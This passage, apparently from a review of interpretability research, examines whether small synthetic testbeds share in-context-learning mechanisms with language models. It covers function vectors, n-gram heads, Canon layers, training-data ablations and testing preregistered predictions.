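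Sun and Toneva also compared two behaviours of GPT-2, predicting the next word in ordinary text and naming parts of speech from few-shot prompts ("tree: noun; run: verb"). Across all next words, the Congruity score was 0.48. It was significantly higher for full stops, similar marks and closing brackets, which depend mostly on syntax, but not for articles and prepositions. The overall score is higher than the average among the sorting algorithms, so scores from different experiments are not comparable.

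The test is hard to apply to a testbed and a language model because the researcher must already know which components each model needs for the task, and both models must process the same inputs. A regression testbed takes numeric vectors as input, so it cannot process English word pairs. A copying or Markov-chain testbed is a better candidate, because the researcher could assign each of its symbols to a token in the language model's vocabulary.

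The test rests on a proof by Sun and Toneva that the similarity of two models' activations limits how much their algorithms can differ. This limit is loose, and the test is weakest, when the algorithm is described so abstractly that many different circuits implement it, as in "both models infer the task and then apply it".

### One task, several vectors

Under a strict standard, mechanisms can differ even within a single model when the prompt format changes. *Causality ≠ Invariance* compared function vectors in four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. It tested seven relations, such as antonyms and cause and effect, each in three formats: open-ended English prompts, open-ended French or Spanish prompts, and multiple-choice prompts. Function vectors for the same relation in different formats were nearly perpendicular.

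To test what the vectors do, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts that mixed antonym examples with English-to-French translations. For the query "salty", the model gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. Adding an antonym vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. An antonym vector from French prompts instead raised the probability of French antonyms, and one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Vectors from the heads that represent a task most consistently across formats raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points in all three cases. Across tasks, however, these vectors had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched, and they did little on prompts without examples.

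The function vectors in this experiment came from the same heads for every prompt format. Judged by its components, the model has one mechanism, but the vectors those heads write for different formats differ as much as unrelated vectors would. A mismatch between a testbed's function vector and a language model's could therefore reflect only the prompt format. Before concluding that the two models work differently, a researcher should check how much the language model's own vectors differ between formats.

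Task vectors can also differ in strength. Vasudeva and colleagues trained their full testbed, a two-layer transformer, on documents in which the pattern of filler words signals which kind of fact comes next. After this pretraining, the model's accuracy on few-shot prompts was close to zero. After fine-tuning on prompts with examples, it could recall facts about subjects that the fine-tuning had left out, and its activations formed a distinct cluster for each kind of fact.

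The researchers compared a version whose filler patterns had been easy to tell apart with one whose patterns had been more alike. Accuracy was similar, but the first had tighter clusters, and the second needed a much larger shift in the activations to change the answer from one kind of fact to another. Both versions have task vectors, but a test that applies a fixed shift might find them only in the first, which is another reason to try several scales.

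### Predicting behaviour without the weights

These difficulties strengthen the case that mechanism is the wrong thing to compare. If several algorithms fit one network, and training with a new seed can produce a different algorithm, a precise account of outputs may be more reliable. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) offer such an account in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* and test it throughout training, which is much more demanding than matching a single accuracy curve.

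They trained transformers on three testbeds (regression, classification, and predicting draws from urns of coloured balls), varying the task diversity K and the length of training in each. They compared the models' outputs with those of the two Bayesian learners from Raventós and colleagues' regression experiment. They call the one that knows the list of training tasks the memorising learner, and the one whose prior covers all possible tasks the generalising learner.

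As in that experiment, the transformers memorised when K was low and generalised when it was high. At intermediate values of K, they first generalised, then memorised with more training. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. The memorising learner predicts the training data better but is more complex, because it has to store every task. Its advantage in accuracy adds up as training continues and eventually outweighs the penalty for complexity. A larger K increases that penalty and delays the switch.

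Their formula weights each learner according to this trade-off and predicts that the transformer's output is the weighted average of the two. In the earlier regression example, with training coefficients 1 and 2 and a true coefficient of 1.4, the memorising learner estimated 1.00 and the generalising one 1.39. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the predicted estimate is 1.29. Wurgaft and colleagues report that, with three fitted parameters, the formula predicts the transformers' outputs almost perfectly, including under training conditions not used for fitting. It also predicts that the time until a model switches to memorising grows faster than in proportion to K, and their experiments showed this pattern.

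For some purposes, the formula is more useful than a description of the circuit. It covers what the model predicts, when its behaviour changes during training and why it favours one strategy over another. A researcher can use it to work out how many tasks to include in the training data, and the answer does not depend on the choice of seed or alignment map. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar pragmatic position, that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict or control a system.

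Wurgaft and colleagues separate these questions from *how* a network carries out its strategy, which they leave to mechanistic work. Suppose one network computes both estimates in separate heads and adds 0.25 × 1.00 to 0.75 × 1.39 to get 1.29, while another reaches 1.29 through a single series of steps. Removing the memorising head from the first network leaves 1.04, but the second has no such head to remove.

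The formula also needs the list of training tasks, which nobody has for a pretrained language model. Even in the testbed, it can predict the effects of changes to training, such as doubling K or stopping earlier, but not of ablating a head or adding a task vector.

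## Checking a testbed's prediction in a language model

Once researchers know a testbed's mechanism, they can use it to predict what a particular change to a language model should do, then make the change and compare the result with the prediction. This is the strongest available check on whether the language model shares the mechanism.

A researcher can check a testbed's prediction by changing a language model's architecture, training data or activations. If adding the testbed's component improves the model, the component is useful there, but it may have helped only because the model had nothing like it before. If few-shot accuracy falls after the researcher removes the kind of training text that the mechanism needs, the behaviour depends on that text, though several mechanisms may need it. Disabling a component of a trained model, or overwriting its activations, tests the mechanism most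 directly because it shows whether the model uses that component. Dong and colleagues' prediction was about activations. They argued from their testbed that a single task vector would fail on tasks that mix two directions, and it did in Llama-7B.

### Fixing the prediction in advance

A prediction is worth little if the researcher can adjust it after seeing the result, so most of the work comes before the change:

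1. Establish the mechanism in the testbed by ablation or patching, and choose a change that should have a specific effect if the language model works the same way.
2. Write down what each rival account implies for that change. If they all imply the same result, choose another change.
3. Fix the model, the measure, the number of training runs and the smallest effect that will count. Tune any settings on separate data.
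4. Choose a control that disturbs the model equally but leaves the mechanism alone, such as random edits to the same number of tokens.
5. Check that the experiment could detect an effect of the chosen size.
6. Publish the plan with a date, make the change and report every result.

Suppose a testbed relies on attention heads that match the last two tokens. A researcher might predict that ablating the ten heads in a pretrained model that show this pattern most strongly will raise the prediction error by at least 5% where the last two tokens have already occurred together, and by less than 1% elsewhere. The prediction fails if no head in the model shows the pattern, if ablating ten random heads from the same layers raises the error as much, or if the error rises just as much elsewhere.

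A vague prediction is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because a model with a different mechanism may also satisfy it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shared mechanism has a prior probability of 0.5 and would produce the predicted result with probability 0.8. If the prediction is only that the model will improve, and a model with a different mechanism would also improve with probability 0.6, success raises the probability of a shared mechanism to just 0.57. If the prediction is specific enough that a different mechanism would produce the result with probability only 0.1, success raises it to 0.89 and failure lowers it to 0.18.

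A failed prediction is easy to explain away by pointing to the language model's size or training data. The plan should therefore state which differences between the testbed and the language model would excuse a failure, and how to test whether they caused it.

### Building n-gram heads into language models

*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces RegBench, the testbed of artificial languages. Each language comes from a random machine with 4 to 12 states, which emits a symbol whenever it moves between states. A prompt contains 10 to 20 strings from one machine, and the test machines never occur in training.

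Akyürek and colleagues examined an eight-layer transformer with one head per layer. The heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous token. The head in layer 5 attended to the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the last two symbols, so on a sequence ending in "n h" it attended to whatever followed each earlier "n h". They call this an n-gram head, which is an induction head that matches a longer stretch of symbols. It did not favour positions where the machine had been in the same state, which one might expect it to do if the transformer were reconstructing the machine.

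The outputs of a 12-layer transformer were consistent with this. The researchers compared next-symbol probabilities by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap. The transformer's predictions were 0.21 from those of a simple model that counts what followed earlier occurrences of the last two symbols, and 0.31 from those of an algorithm that tries to reconstruct the machine. They were closest, at 0.16, to those of a small network that received only such frequencies and learned how to weight them. However, this evidence comes only from attention patterns, output comparisons and probes, so the testbed claim lacks causal support.

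They then built n-gram heads by hand. These heads always attend equally to every position that follows a match, and training sets only what they do with the content. The researchers added the heads to RetNet and GLA, two architectures with linear forms of attention, and tested them on RegBench. They also added the heads to language models with 340 million parameters, including a transformer, and trained these models on seven billion tokens of natural text. They evaluated the language models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better.

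| Model | RegBench: distance from true probabilities | Natural text: perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.203 | 16.96 |
| Transformer with n-gram heads | – | 15.82 |
| RetNet | 0.392 | 16.55 |
| RetNet with n-gram heads | 0.217 | 15.86 |
| GLA | 0.624 | 15.65 |
| GLA, heads that match one token | 0.302 | 15.54 |
| GLA, heads that match one to three tokens | 0.207 | 15.24 |

Perplexity fell in every architecture, and most in the transformer, by 6.7%. The new layers had as many parameters as the ones they replaced, so the improvement does not come from a larger model. In GLA, heads that match a single token lowered perplexity by 0.7% and the full set lowered it by 2.6%, so the longer matches account for most of the gain. The transformer had no version with only single-token heads, so part of its gain could come from replacing each removed layer with three smaller ones.

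The testbed predicted the direction of the effect but not its details. The unmodified transformer was the best of the three architectures on RegBench and the worst on natural text. In GLA, single-token matching produced about three quarters of the total improvement on RegBench but about a quarter on natural text.

This success supports a useful prediction, but if anything it is evidence against a fully shared mechanism. If the transformer had already learned good n-gram heads from natural text, adding them by hand should have changed little. Akyürek and colleagues similarly conclude that models of this size do not learn such heads well from ordinary text. Testing the mechanism would require looking for two-token matching heads in the unmodified transformer, ablating them, and measuring few-shot accuracy, since lower perplexity does not guarantee better few-shot answers.

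### A synthetic playground and 64 pretraining runs

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, checked a wider set of testbed findings. An earlier part of the series introduced a "playground" of synthetic tasks for models with fewer than 100 million parameters. That work also led to Canon layers, which pass information between neighbouring tokens without attention. They add to each token's vector a learned weighted sum of the vectors at that position and the three before it, and they increase a transformer's parameters by at most 0.15%.

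To test whether the playground's results hold at scale, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models on one or two trillion tokens of web text. The models had 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, and each 8-billion run cost roughly $100,000. They were transformers and three kinds of linear model with a fixed-size memory (GLA, GDN and Mamba2). The table compares the results with those of an earlier, smaller experiment on natural text.

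| Playground finding | 1.3B parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3–8B parameters, 1–2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | no clear gain | confirmed |
| Canon layers help GLA most, then GDN, then Mamba2 | not visible | confirmed |
| With Canon layers, GLA matches GDN and beats Mamba2 | differences within noise | confirmed |
| Linear models are poor at retrieving facts from the prompt | visible but less convincing | confirmed |
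| Linear models learn multi-step retrieval more slowly | all models fail | nearly all models close to guessing |

In each of the four transformer settings, even the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them on the average of 13 standard benchmarks, with a gain of 0.8 to 1.5 points. In the smaller experiment, the gain was less than the variation between random seeds. A researcher who stopped after that experiment would have rejected a correct prediction, so the plan needs a check that the experiment is sensitive enough to detect the predicted gain. Allen-Zhu cannot tell whether the extra tokens or the better training text made the gain visible.

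Standard benchmarks miss the confirmed weakness of linear models. In the test that showed it, each prompt gave the birth years of five people, mixed with unrelated text, and asked for one of those years. With 500 tokens of unrelated text, the transformers were right at least 99.5% of the time and the linear models between 72% and 98%. But on the benchmark average, GLA and GDN with Canon layers scored higher than the transformers.

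For multi-step retrieval, the prompt gave three people's birth years, stated that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, and asked when one of these others was born. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. In the playground, a transformer with Canon layers soon became nearly perfect on a similar task, while the linear models struggled. However, the playground supplies examples of the skill throughout training, and models apparently learn it very slowly from the web text.

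Allen-Zhu concludes that the playground is better than real pretraining at telling architectures apart. This is reasonable if the question is which architecture learns a skill more readily from examples. But the multi-step finding remains unconfirmed in real pretraining, and anyone who can always call the real experiment too insensitive will never have to give up a prediction. A fairer test would mix two-step questions into the web text, as Allen-Zhu recommends for other reasons, and compare the architectures.

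The playground did not predict that Canon layers would let a transformer reach a given score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about 30% fewer training tokens. It also did not predict that nearly all models would fail at two-step retrieval after a trillion training tokens. Allen-Zhu also lists as new an output gate that needs less computation (the gate is a part of the linear models that rescales their output), although this improvement first appeared in unreported playground runs.

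These experiments compare performance and do not check whether small and large models share circuits. One possible shared mechanism is that Canon layers do the job of the lower head in the induction circuit. In the sequence A B … A, a Canon layer can copy information about the first A to the position of B, where a later head can find it. Allen-Zhu offers this only as an illustration, and in the playground, Canon layers in the first block alone produced only a small part of the gain on multi-step reasoning. If Canon layers take over this job, models that have them should develop fewer heads that attend to the previous token, in both the playground and the 8-billion-parameter models. A test would also have to separate the effect of Canon layers from that of the change to position encoding that accompanied them in every transformer comparison.

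The results therefore strongly support the playground's usefulness for making predictions, but they are not direct evidence that it shares a mechanism with language models. Useful predictions may be enough for someone choosing an architecture, since a playground run costs 100 to 1,000 times less than one of the large runs, and most of the playground's architecture findings held up where they could be tested in the large runs.

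### Removing parallel structures from training text

Researchers can also test a prediction by adding or removing training data. Adding copying exercises raised induction scores but not few-shot accuracy, while adding synthetic documents taught models to combine word endings. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) instead removed a pattern from the training data. Their hypothesis came from natural text, not a testbed, but the method would work equally well for a testbed's prediction.

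Ordinary passages often contain phrases that follow the same template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" followed shortly by "infant mortality in 2013". Chen and colleagues call such a pair a parallel structure and suggest that models acquire in-context learning by learning to use the earlier phrase to predict the later one. To find the pairs, they trained GPT-2 for one step on earlier phrases and measured how much this raised the log probability of the last token in a later phrase. For example, if the probability of "2013" rose from 0.02 to 0.03, the pair would score log(1.5), or about 0.41. They processed earlier phrases in groups of 128 to save time, and these scores correlated at 0.71 with scores for single phrases.

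In the highest-scoring pairs, they replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one. They then continued pretraining GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters on this text. As controls, they replaced the same number of randomly chosen tokens, or tokens that depend on distant text without forming a parallel structure. The table shows accuracy above chance, in percentage points, averaged over nine tasks with 64 to 128 examples per prompt.

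| Parameters | Clean text | Random tokens replaced | Parallel structures replaced | Other long-range dependencies replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 345 million | 34.8 | 34.9 | 16.7 | 28.1 |
| 744 million | 38.6 | 42.6 | 24.3 | 37.6 |
| 1.6 billion | 38.7 | 41.2 | 24.0 | 37.6 |

Averaged over the four model sizes, replacing parallel structures lowered accuracy by 51.1%, and replacing random tokens lowered it by 1.5%. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 128 examples of each task, the models from the two conditions differed by at most half a point, so the damaged models could still learn the tasks but had become worse at learning them from a prompt.

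Repeated phrases are one kind of parallel structure, and copying heads could learn from them. When the researchers left pairs ending in the same two tokens in the text and replaced only the other kinds of parallel structure, accuracy still fell by 37.9%, and accuracy at copying the input fell by 81.8%. These drops are hard to explain if models learn to copy in context only from literal repetition. They fit the view that models generalise from one kind of template to another.

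The experiment has two limitations. The loss of accuracy shrank from 71% in the smallest model to 37% and 38% in the two largest, so it may be smaller still in much larger models. The models had also already learned to use parallel structures before the experiment. Chen and colleagues put random tokens at the ends of these phrases because this teaches a model to stop relying on the pattern. The experiment therefore shows that the ability is easy to damage in this way, but not that it came from parallel structures. Training models from scratch would have tested that directly, but they could not afford to do so.

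The result supports a claim about training data but doesn't identify the mechanism. Induction heads that match similar tokens, heads that write function vectors, and a Bayesian learner that weighs possible templates could all depend on text with parallel structures. Chen and colleagues conjecture that models use induction heads to predict these structures, but they leave that question to future work. One could extend their experiment by measuring induction and function-vector scores before and after the extra training. If few-shot accuracy halved while the ablation effects of the function-vector heads stayed the same, those heads could not explain the loss.

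### Longer training contexts in synthetic and natural data

A similar pattern in synthetic and natural training can look like a confirmed prediction even if the researchers measured different things. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) propose that a model trained with plenty of relevant information in its context is under less pressure to store that information in its weights.

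For natural pretraining, they trained models with 20 to 750 million parameters on ten billion tokens from long books and varied only the context window, the length of text the model processes at once. Scores on language-understanding and multiple-choice benchmarks peaked at a window of about 2,048 tokens and fell at longer windows, while prediction of ordinary text was best at about 8,192 tokens. This pattern held at every model size.

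In the synthetic experiment, models with up to 7.5 million parameters learned four kinds of task from prompts with varying numbers of examples. The researchers then tested them with correct examples and with examples that consistently followed a wrong rule. A large gap in accuracy between the two means a model follows its prompt instead of a rule stored in its weights. For operations on bits and strings, the gap grew with the number of examples. It did not change for arithmetic modulo 10, and it changed only at the longest context for a letter-shifting cipher.

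These behaviours are related but different, since natural pretraining produced lower scores on benchmarks without supporting context, while the synthetic models became more dependent on examples. Uzunoglu and colleagues did not test the synthetic models without examples, because such short prompts would have been unlike the models' training data. Their fine-tuning of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters is a closer counterpart to the synthetic result. Models fine-tuned with relevant documents in the prompt did better when given documents that supported the right answer, and worse when given misleading documents or none.

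The study does not compare mechanisms between synthetic and natural pretraining. For the synthetic tasks, the researchers measured the average size of the training gradients, which fell only where reliance on examples grew. For natural pretraining and fine-tuning, they measured how the gradients divide between multilayer perceptrons and attention, and found a shift towards attention as relevant context increased. In Qwen3 they also updated one type of component at a time. Updating attention alone made the models more dependent on the documents, and updating the perceptrons alone made them more robust without the documents. These experiments give causal evidence about fine-tuning, but the researchers did not run a matching experiment in the synthetic models.

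So the results make it plausible that longer training contexts encourage reliance on the prompt in both settings, but they don't show that the same internal change is responsible. Repeating the restricted updates on the synthetic tasks would allow a direct comparison. If the mechanism is shared, training only the attention layers should widen the gap on the bit and string tasks but not on arithmetic modulo 10.

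### Real text for a model trained only on synthetic data

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, gave real text to the testbed model itself. They trained a model with about 300 million parameters on 150 billion synthetic tokens, using a new random generator for each sequence. Each generator has 8 to 32 nodes whose values change over time according to random rules, and at each step the values of eight nodes determine one byte (one of 256 symbols). Some nodes change slowly, which creates long-range dependencies like those in natural text.

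With its weights frozen, the model then processed Wikipedia text in six languages. Guessing uniformly among 256 symbols takes eight bits per byte. After one million bytes of context, the model needed between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language. Part of this spread comes from the encoding, which uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Chinese character. The model also compressed six other kinds of data better than three standard methods. On source code it needed 1.54 bits per byte, compared with 1.82 for the best of the others. The difference was smaller on DNA, at 1.94 compared with 1.99.

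Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich used no real text for training, but they chose the generator's settings by how well the model transferred to natural language, so the result on Wikipedia is not a blind prediction. The results on DNA, proteins and audio are closer to a blind test, because the choice did not depend on them. For a stricter test on text, researchers could choose the settings using some languages and report results only on the others.

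Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich describe the trained model as an approximate Bayesian learner over all possible generators. Perfect training would produce a Bayesian learner, but nobody can compute the exact Bayesian prediction for this generator to check how closely the model matches it. Some of the results are also compatible with copying. The model predicts the Rudin–Shapiro sequence, a string of binary digits produced by a simple rule, with a loss of only 0.04 bits per digit after a million digits. Statistics over a few digits cannot predict this sequence, but a model can predict it by matching longer stretches with earlier ones, because only 152 different stretches of 20 digits ever occur in it.

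The experiment supports the claim that a transformer-like model can learn a great deal about a language from its context alone, without having learned any language beforehand. It is weak evidence about how a pretrained language model answers a few-shot prompt, because GPT-J can draw on the French it learned in pretraining, whereas the synthetic model starts every text without such knowledge. Even after a million bytes, or about 200,000 English words, the synthetic model's predictions are worse than those of modern language models.

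The model takes raw bytes as input, so a researcher could compare its mechanisms with those of a language model trained on bytes of real text by giving both the same input. The model has 20 layers, of which 15 use linear attention and five use ordinary attention with 16 heads each. The researcher could ablate those 80 heads one at a time, predict from the results which kinds of head matter for repeated passages, and test the prediction in a model with the same architecture trained on real text.
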